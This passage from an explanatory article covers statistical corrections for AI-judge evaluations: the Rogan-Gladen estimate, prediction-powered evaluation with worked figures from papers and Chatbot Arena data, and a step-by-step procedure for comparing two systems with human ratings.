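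The test estimates λ and several variances from the same 20 ratings, and it treats these imprecise estimates as exact. A permutation test, which uses shuffling as soft pairwise accuracy does, avoids this problem. Here it subtracts the metric's average lead from every f, flips the signs of a text's d and f together, and re-estimates λ after each shuffle. In the simulations, this test gave false alarms in about 5% of trials. It is somewhat less likely to detect a real difference, and it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

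### Correcting a judge by its error rates

An older method applies when the judge gives only a yes or a no, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, where a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Let θ be the true share of acceptable texts. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of acceptable texts that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable texts that it rejects. The judge therefore accepts a share

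p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so q₁ was 0.871 and q₀ was 0.968. If such a judge called 10% of a large set of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. If it called 5% similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%, because most of its positive verdicts would be mistakes.

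The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the large set (65,704 pairs in that study) as on the small one. The estimate is also unstable when the judge is weak. If the judge is guessing, q₀ + q₁ = 1 and the denominator is zero. If it is only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, which magnifies any error in p.

The method fails when the judge reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that carry out transactions in conversation with users. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found, and it reported none in one batch. Dividing zero by the judge's sensitivity gives zero, so the formula produces the same estimate for a faultless batch as for one whose faults the judge missed. Prediction-powered evaluation handles this case better. When the judge gives every text the same score, the adjustment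 is zero and the estimate is the average human rating for the rated sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and many texts, the prediction-powered estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect, even with λ fixed at 1. With the best λ, its variance is the lowest that any well-behaved estimator can have without extra assumptions. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as prediction-powered ones.

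They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, in 414 to 494 conversations per model. The automatic judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The researchers used 10% of the votes for the correction, hid the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval for Claude's win rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
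| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so a Rogan-Gladen interval 0.76 wide rules out only about a quarter of the possible values. The uncorrected judges were worse, because in several cases their intervals never contained the true rate. Even the best corrected intervals did not reduce the number of human votes needed, since by the standard formula for a proportion, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The correction removed the judges' bias, but these judges were barely better than guessing on some of the comparisons.

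*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that with Rogan-Gladen, an evaluator could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models, while prediction-powered evaluation needs new ratings for each one. Reuse works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model's output. In the Arena data, when people preferred the other model, GPT-4o mini agreed with them 74% of the time if that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 44% of the time if it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from a few dozen votes at most, but the gap is large enough to make reuse look risky.

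Two other papers propose ways to make the error-rate approach more reliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the human labels that narrows the interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of texts. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs further assumptions to handle scores on a scale, such as 0 to 100 for readability, so prediction-powered evaluation is the natural choice for such scores.

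### A short procedure

For a developer comparing two systems, the results above suggest the following steps.

1. Choose one specific question for the raters, such as "Could a patient follow these instructions?", and ask about readability separately if it matters. The correction can only estimate the answer to the question that people were asked.

2. Pick the texts to rate at random from the full set, and have people rate both systems' versions of each. If raters see only the hardest texts, the result describes only the hardest texts. With a fixed budget, one rating on each of 400 texts is better than two on each of 200, though a few double ratings are useful for measuring noise.

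3. Rate about 50 texts as a pilot to estimate s_d and ρ, and decide the smallest lead, D, that would change the decision. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size at the 5% level, the number of texts to rate is about 7.85 × s_d² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ D², given plenty of unrated text. If s_d is 20 and D is 3 points, that is about 349 texts without a metric and 293 with one whose ρ is 0.4. A pilot this small gives only a rough ρ, so it is safer to assume a lower one.

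4. Fix the metric, its version and any prompt before collecting the main ratings. Trying 30 metrics on the same ratings and keeping the one with the narrowest interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Score every text, including the rated ones, and use a permutation test if there are only a few dozen ratings.

5. Report the corrected lead with its interval, and beside it the lead from the human ratings alone and the lead from the metric alone. Give L, U, λ and ρ, and say who the raters were and how the texts were chosen. If the corrected interval is hardly narrower than the human one, the metric saved almost nothing, and the next evaluation can do without it.
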